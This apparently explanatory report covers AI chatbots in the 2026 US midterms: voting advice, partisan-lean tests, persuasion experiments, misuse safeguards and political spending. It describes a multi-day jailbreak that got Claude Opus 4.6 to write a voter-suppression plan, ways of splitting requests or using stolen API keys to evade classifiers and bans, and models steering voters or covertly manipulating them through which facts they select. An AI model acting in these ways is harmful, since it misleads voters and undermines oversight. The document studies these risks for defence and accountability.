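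An outright recommendation saves the voter the most effort, but it requires a set of values. If Taylor hadn't said whether she cared more about rent or policing, the model would have had to choose between them for her. The New Republic has raised concerns about who would control that choice, especially while the federal government is pressing AI companies over political bias.

### What Claude is told to do, and what it did

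In April, Anthropic said that Claude's political answers should help people reach their own conclusions and not steer them toward a viewpoint. A list of positions clearly fits this goal. Matching positions to the voter's values can fit it too, because the voter supplies the values. It is harder to tell whether an answer that ends with one name fits, even if the voter asked for one.

In the mayoral race, for example, Taylor wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from reaching the general election, and was choosing between Bass and a city council member, Nithya Raman. Claude chose Bass. But in a primary where the top two advance, a voter who wants to block one candidate should usually support the rival that candidate is most likely to push into third place. If Bass was safely ahead, that rival was Raman. Claude's advice therefore depended on a reading of the polls as well as on Taylor's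 values. Bass and Raman both advanced.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Use AI This Election*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives a more detailed example. Alexander told Claude that he was a centrist liberal who supported building more housing, and named three political writers he liked. He then asked for information and advice on each race on his California primary ballot.

For state superintendent of schools, Claude judged the candidates by the views of one of those writers, Kelsey Piper. Piper supports teaching reading with phonics, so Claude recommended Al Muratsuchi, who had co-written a law to fund it. Alexander voted for another candidate, Joshua Newman, but thought Claude's answer was better than any voter guide he had seen.

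He also asked about Measure A, which would renew a $48 yearly tax on each parcel of land to support community colleges. Claude gave arguments for both sides and leaned weakly toward yes. It reported that a flooring company with contracts from the college district had supplied about half of the campaign's money. Nobody had filed an official argument against the measure, so a voter relying on the ballot pamphlet could easily have missed the company's role.

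In the same answer, Claude made a mistake that few voters would catch. It suggested that abstaining would make the measure, which needed a two-thirds majority, harder to pass. California counts only the votes cast on the measure, so an abstention has no effect, while each no vote takes two yes votes to offset.

Alexander graded Claude on ten races where he had started out undecided. In five, Claude chose the candidate he eventually voted for. In three it chose his second choice, and in two it chose someone he disagreed with but could understand. He had read Claude's advice before voting, so the advice may have caused some of the agreement. He also thought Claude had treated him as a single-issue voter on housing and had avoided Republicans because he called himself a liberal.

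At the end, Alexander asked Claude to ignore his beliefs and say whom it would recommend if it knew nothing about him. Claude changed four of its picks. This is hard to reconcile with the goal of not steering people, although he had asked directly for a recommendation. His beliefs were still in the conversation, so this wasn't a clean test of Claude's own leanings.

### Judges and ballot measures

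People asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations in September. In its December post, Anthropic reported that most people wanted information, but that requests for help were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures. Anthropic counted people who wanted help weighing their options together with those who wanted help deciding, so some may have wanted only a comparison.

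These contests get little news coverage. Candidates for judge often avoid saying how they would rule, and many states leave party labels off the ballot in judicial races. Suppose a voter without help would pick the judge who suits her better half the time. Advice that is right 75% of the time would improve her chances by 25 percentage points. In a race for governor, party labels and news coverage might already give her a 90% chance of choosing well, and following the same advice would lower that to 75%.

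Bad advice is also harder to notice when a race gets little news coverage. Many voters would notice if Claude got a governor's position on abortion wrong, but if it attributed a ruling to the wrong judge, they might have no news story to check it against.

Such errors matter more in small elections. Suppose 20,000 people vote for a county judge and 1,000 of them consult the same chatbot. If it leads 300 to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 600 votes, or three percentage points. Friends and neighbors also give bad advice, but their mistakes vary from person to person.

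The sources Claude uses for prominent races may not help much with races for county judge. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for and cited on the 2026 Senate races, and found that Claude relied on Wikipedia. Most candidates for county judge don't have a Wikipedia article, so Claude would have to depend more on local news, endorsements and the candidates' own websites.

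### Making a model choose

In October, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested which candidates OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 would choose if pressed for an answer. The studio questioned both models through the developer interface with web search switched on, and didn't test Claude.

Convovo asked each model three times whom to vote for in each of 479 races for Congress and governor, which produced 1,437 answers per model. The prompt told the model to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding," according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The prompt named the race but not the candidates. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) calculated the main counts from Convovo's public data.

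| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |

When they chose a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. Counting every answer, including refusals, GPT chose the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 66% of the time. The IBTimes UK headline *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) therefore overstates the result.

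GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. These figures show how consistently each model favored a party, not how strongly. A model that found one party's candidate only slightly better in every race could still choose that party nearly every time.

The models also researched the races differently. GPT searched more often for positions on healthcare and abortion, and sometimes didn't search for the Republican candidate at all. Grok searched for positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and found a Christian conservative voter guide when researching 39% of its answers.

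Parikh then switched off web search in 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT chose the Democrat in 24 races, the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean came from its training and Grok's from its searches.

His conclusion about GPT is plausible, since the lean remained without search. The evidence about Grok is weaker. As 林 points out, Parikh removed search and added names at the same time, and either change could have made Grok refuse. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens, or small units of text, that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see. If those tokens contained instructions about politics, they could have influenced what Grok searched for.

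### How people ordinarily ask

Voters rarely demand one name and forbid hedging. When Convovo put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused. OpenAI told the technology news site TechCrunch that the developer interface doesn't reflect people's experience of ChatGPT. Parikh later bypassed the apps' restrictions with simple prompts, and the recommendations he got largely matched his earlier results. He argues that the same leanings could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

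*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University study by the Algorithms+Elections Project, examined more ordinary use. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and asked questions through their own accounts between 31 October and 3 November. One question gave the voter's main concern, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to support for the Senate. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to such questions.

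The researchers asked ChatGPT each question twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favoring Democrats) to +3 (favoring Republicans). With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or roughly a tenth of a point on that scale. The researchers think the difference came from what the answers emphasized, because the tone and sources were about the same.

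This average is small, but individual answers can change much more. ChatGPT's answer to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy was rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer was rated −3. Some differences like this happen by chance.

The Princeton results are preliminary and cover only ChatGPT, but they suggest that a forced-choice test is a poor guide to what most people see. They also point to a bias that Convovo's forced-choice test would miss because it asked every question without a user's history. The Times anecdotes suggest that Claude may be more willing than ChatGPT to name a candidate once it knows someone's values, but they can't show how often this happens because reporters look for people with a good story.

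### Experiments on persuasion

A chatbot could also change someone's vote without recommending a candidate. Two large studies published in December 2025, both of which Rand worked on, measured how far chatbots could move people's political views when researchers told the chatbots to try.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., Nature, 2025) reports experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants gave their views of the candidates before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading ones.

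In the US experiment, 2,306 people discussed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump with chatbots about two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect researchers had measured for video ads in earlier presidential elections. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

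The chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, and became less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Some of what they presented as fact was wrong, and in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., Science, 2025) examined what makes a chatbot persuasive by testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The most persuasive version moved people who had disagreed with it about 25 points toward its position.

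About 40% of the effect remained a month later. A 10-point shift would therefore shrink to about 4 points, which could still influence the November vote of someone who had the conversation in early October.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive models used many factual claims, and a model that keeps adding claims may run out of accurate ones. A company or campaign that trains a chatbot to win arguments should therefore expect more errors, though this doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones.

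### Would the same thing happen to a Claude user?

In these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and told the chatbot which side to take. Someone asking Claude about a ballot chooses the subject, can ask for the other side, and can stop at any time. Claude also has instructions to present several views. These differences probably make a large shift in one direction less likely, so the Nature and Science figures are better estimates of what a deliberate campaign could do than of what Claude does by default.

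But people who ask for help are often undecided, which may make them easier to influence. The Nature study found smaller effects in the US presidential race than in Canada or Poland, perhaps because Americans already knew a lot about the candidates. It also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. If familiarity does make people harder to persuade, they are easier to persuade in unfamiliar contests, which are the ones they most often ask Claude for help with.

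A model can also influence people unintentionally through which facts it includes and which it puts first, since the experiments suggest that facts account for much of the persuasion. According to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, found that language models can covertly manipulate users on some political topics through their choice of information, wording and sources. Telling a model not to persuade rules out open advocacy, but the model still has to make these choices.

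Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a plan to test VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant that uses verified sources, against other tools voters use to learn about elections. Velez similarly recommends a chatbot that draws on a checked database of candidates' positions instead of the whole internet. For a race like county judge, though, someone would first have to collect that information.

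## Preventing election misuse

Anthropic lets campaigns use Claude to persuade voters, but not to deceive them. As Anthropic explained in April, its Usage Policy, which sets the rules for customers, prohibits five kinds of election abuse:

- political campaigns that rely on deception
- fake digital content meant to influence politics
- voter fraud
- interference with voting systems
- misleading information about how voting works

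In 2024, Anthropic had specifically ruled out targeting voting machines and obstructing the counting or certification of votes.

A campaign can still ask Claude for a speech, a fundraising email or a leaflet criticizing an opponent's record. Other requests are harder to judge because the same text could be used honestly or deceptively. Suppose a group that supports a school bond asks for 20 versions of a letter to the local newspaper. This is ordinary campaigning if 20 members will each pick a letter, edit it and sign it, but it is deceptive if a consultant will sign all 20 with invented names. Claude can't see who signs the letters, so it has to judge by what the user says about the plan.

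If a user asks for a speech in which a senator admits to taking bribes, Claude could reasonably write it for a comedy sketch that nobody would mistake for news. The speech would be fake content if the user wanted it to look like a leaked transcript. Anthropic noted in 2024 that Claude could produce only text, which ruled out deepfake images, audio and video but not fake transcripts.

### From refusal to account ban

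Anthropic has several chances to stop someone from breaking its election rules. Suppose a consultant asks Claude for 200 comments against a school bond, each written as if by a different invented resident. Claude's training should lead it to refuse. This protection is part of the model, so it also works in products other companies build on Claude.

On Claude.ai, the system prompt adds another layer of protection, but a consultant could avoid it by using the developer interface.

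If the consultant hid the purpose and Claude wrote the comments, a classifier might still detect 200 opinions on one bond under 200 names. In 2024, Anthropic had people check the work of its automated systems. Anthropic could also modify prompts on Claude.ai, for example by adding a warning to a suspicious message before Claude answered it.

The threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. If the consultant had four employees write 50 comments each from separate accounts, no single account would look very unusual, but an investigator who compared the accounts could notice that they were all writing about the same bond.

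Anthropic can then ban the accounts. In 2024, it said it suspended accounts only in extreme cases. It also said it audited how customers used the developer interface and worked with Amazon and Google to find election abuse by people using Claude through those companies' cloud services. A banned user may open a new account or switch to another company's model, so warning other companies also helps.

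### Misuse in ordinary-looking steps

A more careful consultant might split the request for 200 fake comments into smaller ones, asking for common objections to the bond on Monday, descriptions of typical local residents on Tuesday, and a paragraph rewritten in several voices on Wednesday. An honest campaign could make all three requests, so a classifier that checked them one at a time would be unlikely to flag any of them. To detect the plan, a system has to check the whole conversation, or all of the account's activity that week.

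This approach can also flag more innocent people. If 1,000 accounts make all three requests and 10 belong to people planning to invent residents, flagging every account with this pattern would catch those 10 along with 990 honest users. It would therefore be better to use the pattern to choose accounts for closer review than to ban people automatically. Other evidence, such as several accounts producing nearly identical text, could narrow the list.

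Before the midterms, ISD and the McCain Institute helped Anthropic improve its detection of misuse, but the account from the radio station Twin Cities News Talk doesn't separate their contributions.

ISD had already worked with Anthropic in 2024, when its director of technology and society, Isabelle Frances-Wright, helped with what Anthropic calls policy vulnerability testing. Anthropic and its partners first choose which subjects and kinds of abuse to test, such as targeting particular voters or creating disinformation, and then test how the model responds.

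Outside researchers can also contribute evidence that Anthropic lacks. A disinformation researcher may find 50 fake accounts on a social network without knowing which AI model wrote their posts, while Anthropic may see someone generating similar posts but not know where they will appear. The two are more likely to recognize the operation if they compare findings.

### What the April tests measured

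In April, Anthropic tested two models with 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. A model passed by refusing the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones, so one that refused everything would score only 50%.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 99.8% of them, which means it failed once. Anthropic's post doesn't say whether Sonnet refused a legitimate request, such as writing a campaign leaflet, or complied with a harmful one, such as writing election misinformation. The second kind of failure would be more serious because it could mislead voters.

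Opus 4.7's perfect score on 300 harmful requests is good evidence that its failure rate on similar prompts is below 1%, but it doesn't rule out a lower rate, such as 0.3%. A model that complied with 1% of such requests would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through all 300 without a failure. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance would be about 40%.

Someone determined to misuse Claude can also try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Classifiers and investigators help because 100 similar attempts are much easier to notice than one.

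In a second test, Anthropic simulated influence operations that used realistic tactics over several messages. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. These lower scores are probably a better guide to how Claude would handle a persistent operator, although Anthropic says the models have additional monitoring and a system prompt once deployed.

The meaning of 94% depends on what Anthropic counted. If it scored whole conversations, about one simulated operation in 17 got an inappropriate reply. If it scored individual replies, and failures were independent, a ten-message operation would have about a 46% chance of getting at least one. The post also doesn't give the number of conversations. With 100 per model, the four-point gap between Opus and Sonnet could easily be due to chance, while with 1,000 it would probably be real.

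### A jailbreak two weeks before the vote

*Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the news site Transformer got Claude Opus 4.6 to write a plan for discouraging Americans from voting. The conversation ran to nearly 50,000 words over several days. Getting a model to break its rules like this is called jailbreaking.

An anonymous source obtained the plan first, and Transformer got a similar result on a separate account, so this was probably not a fluke. But two successes don't show how often similar attempts would fail. Carrying out the plan would also have cost millions of dollars, so a user who obtained it would still have been far from running an actual operation.

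Opus 4.6 was older than the models in Anthropic's April tests, but paying customers could still choose it in October. Someone trying to misuse Claude will use whichever available model is easiest to manipulate. Scores for the newest models therefore can't show how safe the whole product is unless Anthropic also tests the older models it still offers or monitors them in the same way.

The length of the conversation should have helped Anthropic detect the misuse. Michael Tchuindjang, who studies jailbreaking at UWE Bristol, told Transformer that "the conversation itself can become the attack surface." A system that checked only the latest message could miss the gradual change of direction, but the whole exchange contained several days of evidence.

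### Could Claude run a campaign by itself?

The simulated operations were set up as if a person were directing Claude. Before launching Opus 4.7 and the more capable, restricted-access Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested whether a model could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting.

The latest models refused nearly every task when their training and safeguards were in place. Anthropic then tested models without safeguards to measure their capabilities, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks.

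The main obstacle for these two models was often their refusal to do the work, not a lack of ability. Their refusals therefore matter more than those of earlier models, which would have failed at many of the tasks anyway.

A model that completes more than half of the tasks is still far from able to run a whole campaign. If an operation needed five tasks in a row and a model had a 60% chance of completing each one, it would finish all five only about 8% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the models would still need substantial human direction. But a person who fixed the failed steps could get much further than the model alone, and might need far fewer helpers than they would without it.

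Claude's refusals don't affect what other companies' models will do. If a model that anyone can download and modify becomes as capable as Claude, someone running an influence operation could remove the model's safeguards and run it where no company can monitor it. Social networks would then have to catch the operation from its accounts and posts.

### Fake news sites and stolen political data

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

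One operation worked for commercial clients and targeted the United States and other countries. According to Stokel-Walker's summary, it used Claude to write content for about 70 fake news outlets, and more than 250 fake accounts posted comments to amplify it. A network like this could just as easily publish stories about a candidate. It would be hard to spot from individual requests, since asking Claude for a short news article is normal.

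In another case, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, media organizations, think tanks and the companies that supplied their software in the spring of 2026. The hacker used Claude throughout the attacks. They broke into a platform for managing political campaigns and stole about 140,000 records, including information about people's political opinions. The hacker also took over a news outlet's website and used it to collect information about thousands of readers' browsers while looking for the editors' login details.

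Anthropic believes one person was responsible for all of this. In its threat report, the company argues that AI now lets individuals run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The case supports that argument, although Anthropic chose it as an especially striking example.

For a month, the hacker used other customers' API keys, the codes that let software use Claude and charge the right account. The activity therefore appeared to come from those customers. A ban would have cut off a legitimate customer while the hacker moved on to another key.

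### False claims that reach Claude through the web

Someone without an account can also use Claude to spread false claims. If they publish the claims online and Claude finds them in a web search, Claude may repeat them to someone who asked an honest question.

The Global Disinformation Index, which studies disinformation on news sites, tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, a French model, in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The questions covered subjects with little or no mainstream news coverage, which researchers call data voids. Across 128 answers from each model, Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites about 70% of the time and Mistral 71%, which is effectively the same rate for samples of this size.

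GDI looked for subjects where reliable sources were scarce, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that Claude usually repeats Russian propaganda. It does suggest that a model may rely on whatever it finds when there is little else to read. County judge races and local ballot measures also get little coverage, and a fake local news site could fill that gap.

The usual misuse safeguards don't help here, because the voter's question is innocent and a classifier would correctly classify it that way. GDI suggests keeping search tools away from sites it can link to hostile governments. This would block known sites, but their owners could move to new addresses. Claude could also tell the user when an answer depends on a single unfamiliar source, which would help with sites that nobody has identified yet.

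### Protecting election offices and campaigns from hacking

Anthropic can reduce the risk of hacking by keeping attackers from using Claude and helping defenders fix their systems. The October post reported stronger cyber protections for election infrastructure and campaigns. The September threat report found no malicious hacking with Claude's Mythos or Fable models, which have safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. The attackers it describes used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

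Anthropic has also tried to give defenders a head start. In April it kept Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it let technology firms and operators of critical infrastructure use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) urged Anthropic to consider how to extend this protection to all software that elections depend on.

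The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that AI increases the scale of a familiar threat but doesn't create a new kind. Election offices have been improving their defenses since Russian hackers probed state voter registration databases in 2016. Most states now monitor their networks, make regular backups, and require a second form of identification when staff log in to those databases.

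Paper offers even stronger protection. About a quarter of votes in 2016 had no paper record, but nearly every vote now has one. If officials suspect that hackers changed an electronic count, they can check the ballots by hand. States also require backups such as preprinted ballots and paper lists of voters in case equipment fails at a polling place. These measures work just as well whether a person or an AI model found a flaw in the voting system.

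A campaign can't take back 140,000 records once someone has copied them, whereas a county can recount its ballots. Campaigns also tend to be temporary and have many new volunteers, which may make good security harder to maintain.

Funding is another weakness. The federal government spent more than $1 billion on election technology between 2018 and 2024 and offered free security checks, but has since withdrawn much of its support. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75% of local election officials said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to make up for the cuts. Election offices can still take many inexpensive precautions, including automatic updates, password managers, and training staff to recognize fraudulent emails.

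The September threat report makes these precautions more urgent. It describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group mainly targeted governments and defense organizations in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, not US election offices. But a county that relies on software to recognize known malware would be vulnerable to the same approach. Requiring a second form of identification would still help, because it doesn't depend on recognizing a particular program.

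Nine days before the election, Compton (2026) reported in *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* that Claude had accessed the data through the state's public data hub. Georgia officials said it hadn't accessed voter files or the voter registration system. Reading a public data hub can't change anyone's registration, but people could still misuse public information, for example to target voters with false messages.

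### Why detected misuse is a minimum

Anthropic concluded in December that misuse had remained rare during the midterms. This fits its September sample, in which about 0.002% of US conversations broke the election rules. Like any automated count, that figure could be too high or too low. Operations that investigators have confirmed are much less likely to be false alarms, so their number is better understood as a minimum.

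Some operations will escape notice because they use stolen keys, spread their requests across many accounts, or make only requests that look ordinary. Others will use a different company's model, so Anthropic's figures can't measure total AI-assisted election misuse.

The September threat report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted through August, so it can't show what happened in the two months before the vote. Investigations also take time, so an operation from October 2026 may not be identified until well into 2027.

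Researchers could estimate how many operations Anthropic misses by comparing its findings with those of outside researchers. Suppose Anthropic found 20 operations and outside researchers independently found 10, including 5 that Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic would have caught half of the outsiders' cases. If it also caught half of all operations, there would be about 40 in total, 15 of which neither group had found. The true total would probably be higher, because clumsy operations are easier for everyone to find.

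## How OpenAI and Google prepared, and who checks the companies

OpenAI and Google also got voting data from Democracy Works. OpenAI had announced its partnership by June. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) set out Google's plans on 9 September. OpenAI updated its election page on 20 October, six days after Anthropic's post.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
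|---|---|---|---|
| Source of voting data | Democracy Works | Democracy Works | State and local governments, Democracy Works |
| Where voters see it | Claude.ai | ChatGPT | Search, AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app |
| Status | On 14 October, promised for later that month | Live by 20 October | "Rolling out" on 9 September |
| Languages | Supplier's data in English and Spanish | "Across languages" | Supplier's data in English and Spanish |
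| Election results | Latest official tally | Associated Press counts | Associated Press counts |
| Campaign use | Persuasion allowed, deception banned | Mass campaign messages banned, everyday writing and planning allowed | Advertisers must verify themselves and disclose synthetic content |
| AI-made media | No image, video or audio models | Watermarks and signed metadata | Watermarks, signed metadata and YouTube labels |
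| Published tests | Evenhandedness, misuse and web search | Political bias | None in the September post |

Google's choice of products probably matters most, because AI Overviews appear above ordinary search results and reach people who never open a chatbot. In June, Google's default search still left AI content out of election results, according to Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). The September post lists AI Overviews among the places getting election tools, which suggests Google had relaxed that policy.

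On election night, ChatGPT and Google took their numbers from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that collects counts from election offices. Anthropic planned to use official tallies. Two chatbots could therefore show different totals for the same race because one source had updated first.

The companies differ most on campaigns. Suppose a candidate for the state senate wants 5,000 versions of a truthful email, each written for a different kind of voter. OpenAI prohibits this as campaign messaging at scale, while Anthropic allows it as long as the emails aren't deceptive. OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce because no one has to decide whether the emails are honest, but it also blocks legitimate work. Bernard points out that OpenAI's formal policy went further and banned any use for political campaigning, so a campaign manager who read both documents in June could not have been sure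 what was allowed.

OpenAI and Google both label images in two ways. SynthID, which Google developed, changes an image in ways that software can detect but people can't see, and these changes usually survive a screenshot. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches signed information about where the image came from, which is more detailed but easier to lose. A determined person can remove both. OpenAI also began responding to requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons, so that a made-up scene of someone dumping ballots would be harder to pass off as a photograph.

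OpenAI gave makers of voting systems and state election authorities free access to models that find security flaws. Google offered election officials and campaigns a similar program, along with protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. As of June, Bernard had found no Anthropic security program specifically for elections, although the company had given selected partners access to Mythos Preview.

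Anthropic published the most test results of the three companies, but none of them appears to have published the share of its voting answers that were correct. ChatGPT and Gemini both did better than Claude in ISD's June test, even though OpenAI and Google had published fewer results.

### One supplier for three companies

A shared supplier makes the chatbots more consistent. If a county moves a polling place, its election office can tell Democracy Works once instead of contacting three companies, and the correction can reach all of them. Neighbors who ask different chatbots should also get the same deadline, which leaves less room for rumors that one company is misleading voters.

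The risk is that all three will be wrong together. Suppose 1% of the local deadlines in each company's data are wrong. If two companies collected their data separately and made unrelated mistakes, a voter who asked both chatbots about a deadline would get two wrong answers about once in 10,000 times. About 198 times in 10,000, exactly one answer would be wrong, and the voter would see the disagreement and know to check. With shared data, both chatbots would give the same wrong answer 100 times in 10,000.

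A late update has the same effect. If a court extends a registration deadline on Friday evening and Democracy Works doesn't update its record until noon on Saturday, all three chatbots could tell people on Saturday morning that they are too late to register.

Google could catch some of these errors by comparing the data it gets from governments with Democracy Works' records. Anthropic and OpenAI could check a few hundred records a day against state websites, starting with states where a court has just ruled.

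### What lawmakers and voting-rights groups asked for

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies on 16 March 2026. Warner (2026) asked AI developers to attach origin information to the media their products make, and to require the same from companies that resell their models. He also asked them to share detection tools and to set up channels for journalists and victims of impersonation. These requests concern fake pictures, audio and video, so a company could meet all of them and still give voters the wrong registration deadline. Many of the requests hardly apply to Anthropic, which doesn't make models for images, video or audio.

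After a similar request in 2024, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2024) published replies from 20 companies, including all three discussed here, and named four that hadn't replied. Warner doesn't appear to have published any replies to the 2026 letters.

Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to seven AI companies on 13 May about the accuracy of their answers on candidates for federal office (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026). They asked whether each company had audited those answers, whether it would publish the findings before November, and how quickly it corrected errors that candidates reported.

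Their six questions are mostly about candidates, and a company could answer all of them without revealing how often its chatbot gets voting rules wrong. In one, they asked the companies to promise not to down-rank official campaign and congressional websites. That would help a chatbot report a candidate's positions accurately, but it would also give politicians more control over how chatbots describe them.

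The companies replied. In a second letter, dated 7 July and also published by the Office of Rep. Lawler (2026), the two members wrote that the companies had acknowledged the limits of voluntary safeguards. The two members also urged four federal agencies to work together on monitoring AI threats to the election. One of the four, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), had too few commissioners in October to act on complaints.

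In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), 24 organizations, including civil rights and voting groups, asked that chatbots stop answering questions about when, where or how to vote and instead send people to an election office or a trusted nonpartisan source. Anthropic had done roughly this in 2024, but by October Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all moving toward having their chatbots answer directly. The groups' approach prevents wrong answers from the chatbot, but it helps only people who follow the link.

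### The law on chatbots' voting answers

No federal or state law appears to require chatbots to give correct voting information. Several proposals come close to the subject.

A New Jersey bill would require chatbots that provide election information to disclose that they use generative AI, with penalties for those that don't, according to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A4729* (2026). Legilist's *A 4729* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee on 11 May. Complying with it would not ensure that the election information Claude gives, such as the location of a polling place, is correct.

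A New York bill, also in committee, deals with liability for incorrect or harmful information from chatbots on any subject, according to PolicyRisk's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information* (2026). Such a law might give companies a stronger reason to check their chatbots' answers, but a voter who missed a deadline because of a chatbot's error would probably struggle to prove what the lost vote was worth.

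OpenAI supports two federal bills. One would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made content about federal candidates, and the other would have a federal commission write voluntary AI guidelines for election offices. Bernard observes that neither bill seems to place any burden on the companies whose models make the content.

The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on AI accuracy mainly targets political slant. As The New Republic describes it, a company could be committing consumer fraud if it steered its chatbot toward "undisclosed ideological objectives." That description doesn't fit a chatbot that gives an outdated deadline from an old county web page. Lawler and Gottheimer, who had pressed the companies on accuracy, warned in a letter published by Gottheimer's office that the policy could weaken protections against discrimination. The commission took comments until 31 July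 and doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

### Anthropic's political spending

Anthropic funded a group that favored some of the candidates voters were asking Claude about. It gave Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) links the nonprofit to three political action committees (PACs), which raise money to support or oppose candidates. One backs Republicans, one backs Democrats, and the third works with both parties.

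Anthropic (2026) said it made the July gift because AI is progressing so quickly. It argued that governments need to start building the capacity now to verify companies' safety claims and block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also said that Public First Action can't use either gift to influence any candidate's election.

Under this restriction, Anthropic's money didn't directly buy campaign ads, but it could still have helped candidates indirectly. If a group plans to spend $20 million from other donors on public education and Anthropic pays for that instead, the group can spend the other donors' money on candidates. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, so more than $60 million came from other donors.

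Anthropic's employees also gave money, and the restriction on the company's gifts didn't apply to theirs. Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and five other employees gave it more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. A super PAC can accept donations of any size but can't give money to candidates. Altogether, employees gave $5.29 million to candidates and groups involved in the fight over AI policy, according to Transformer's count of FEC filings.

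Some of that money went to AnthroPAC, which the company formed in April. Employees can voluntarily give it up to $5,000 each a year, and it donates to both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) reports that the PAC had given candidates $198,250 by 1 December. Many large corporations have PACs like this one, but the $40 million is much more unusual.

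The opposing super PAC network, Leading the Future, had more money at first. It favors light regulation and a single national AI law, and it started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million, as Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports. Their donation raises a similar question about ChatGPT, although it came from the couple and not from OpenAI.

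The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favored regulation spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who promised similar AI rules and said he wouldn't take his cues from either company.

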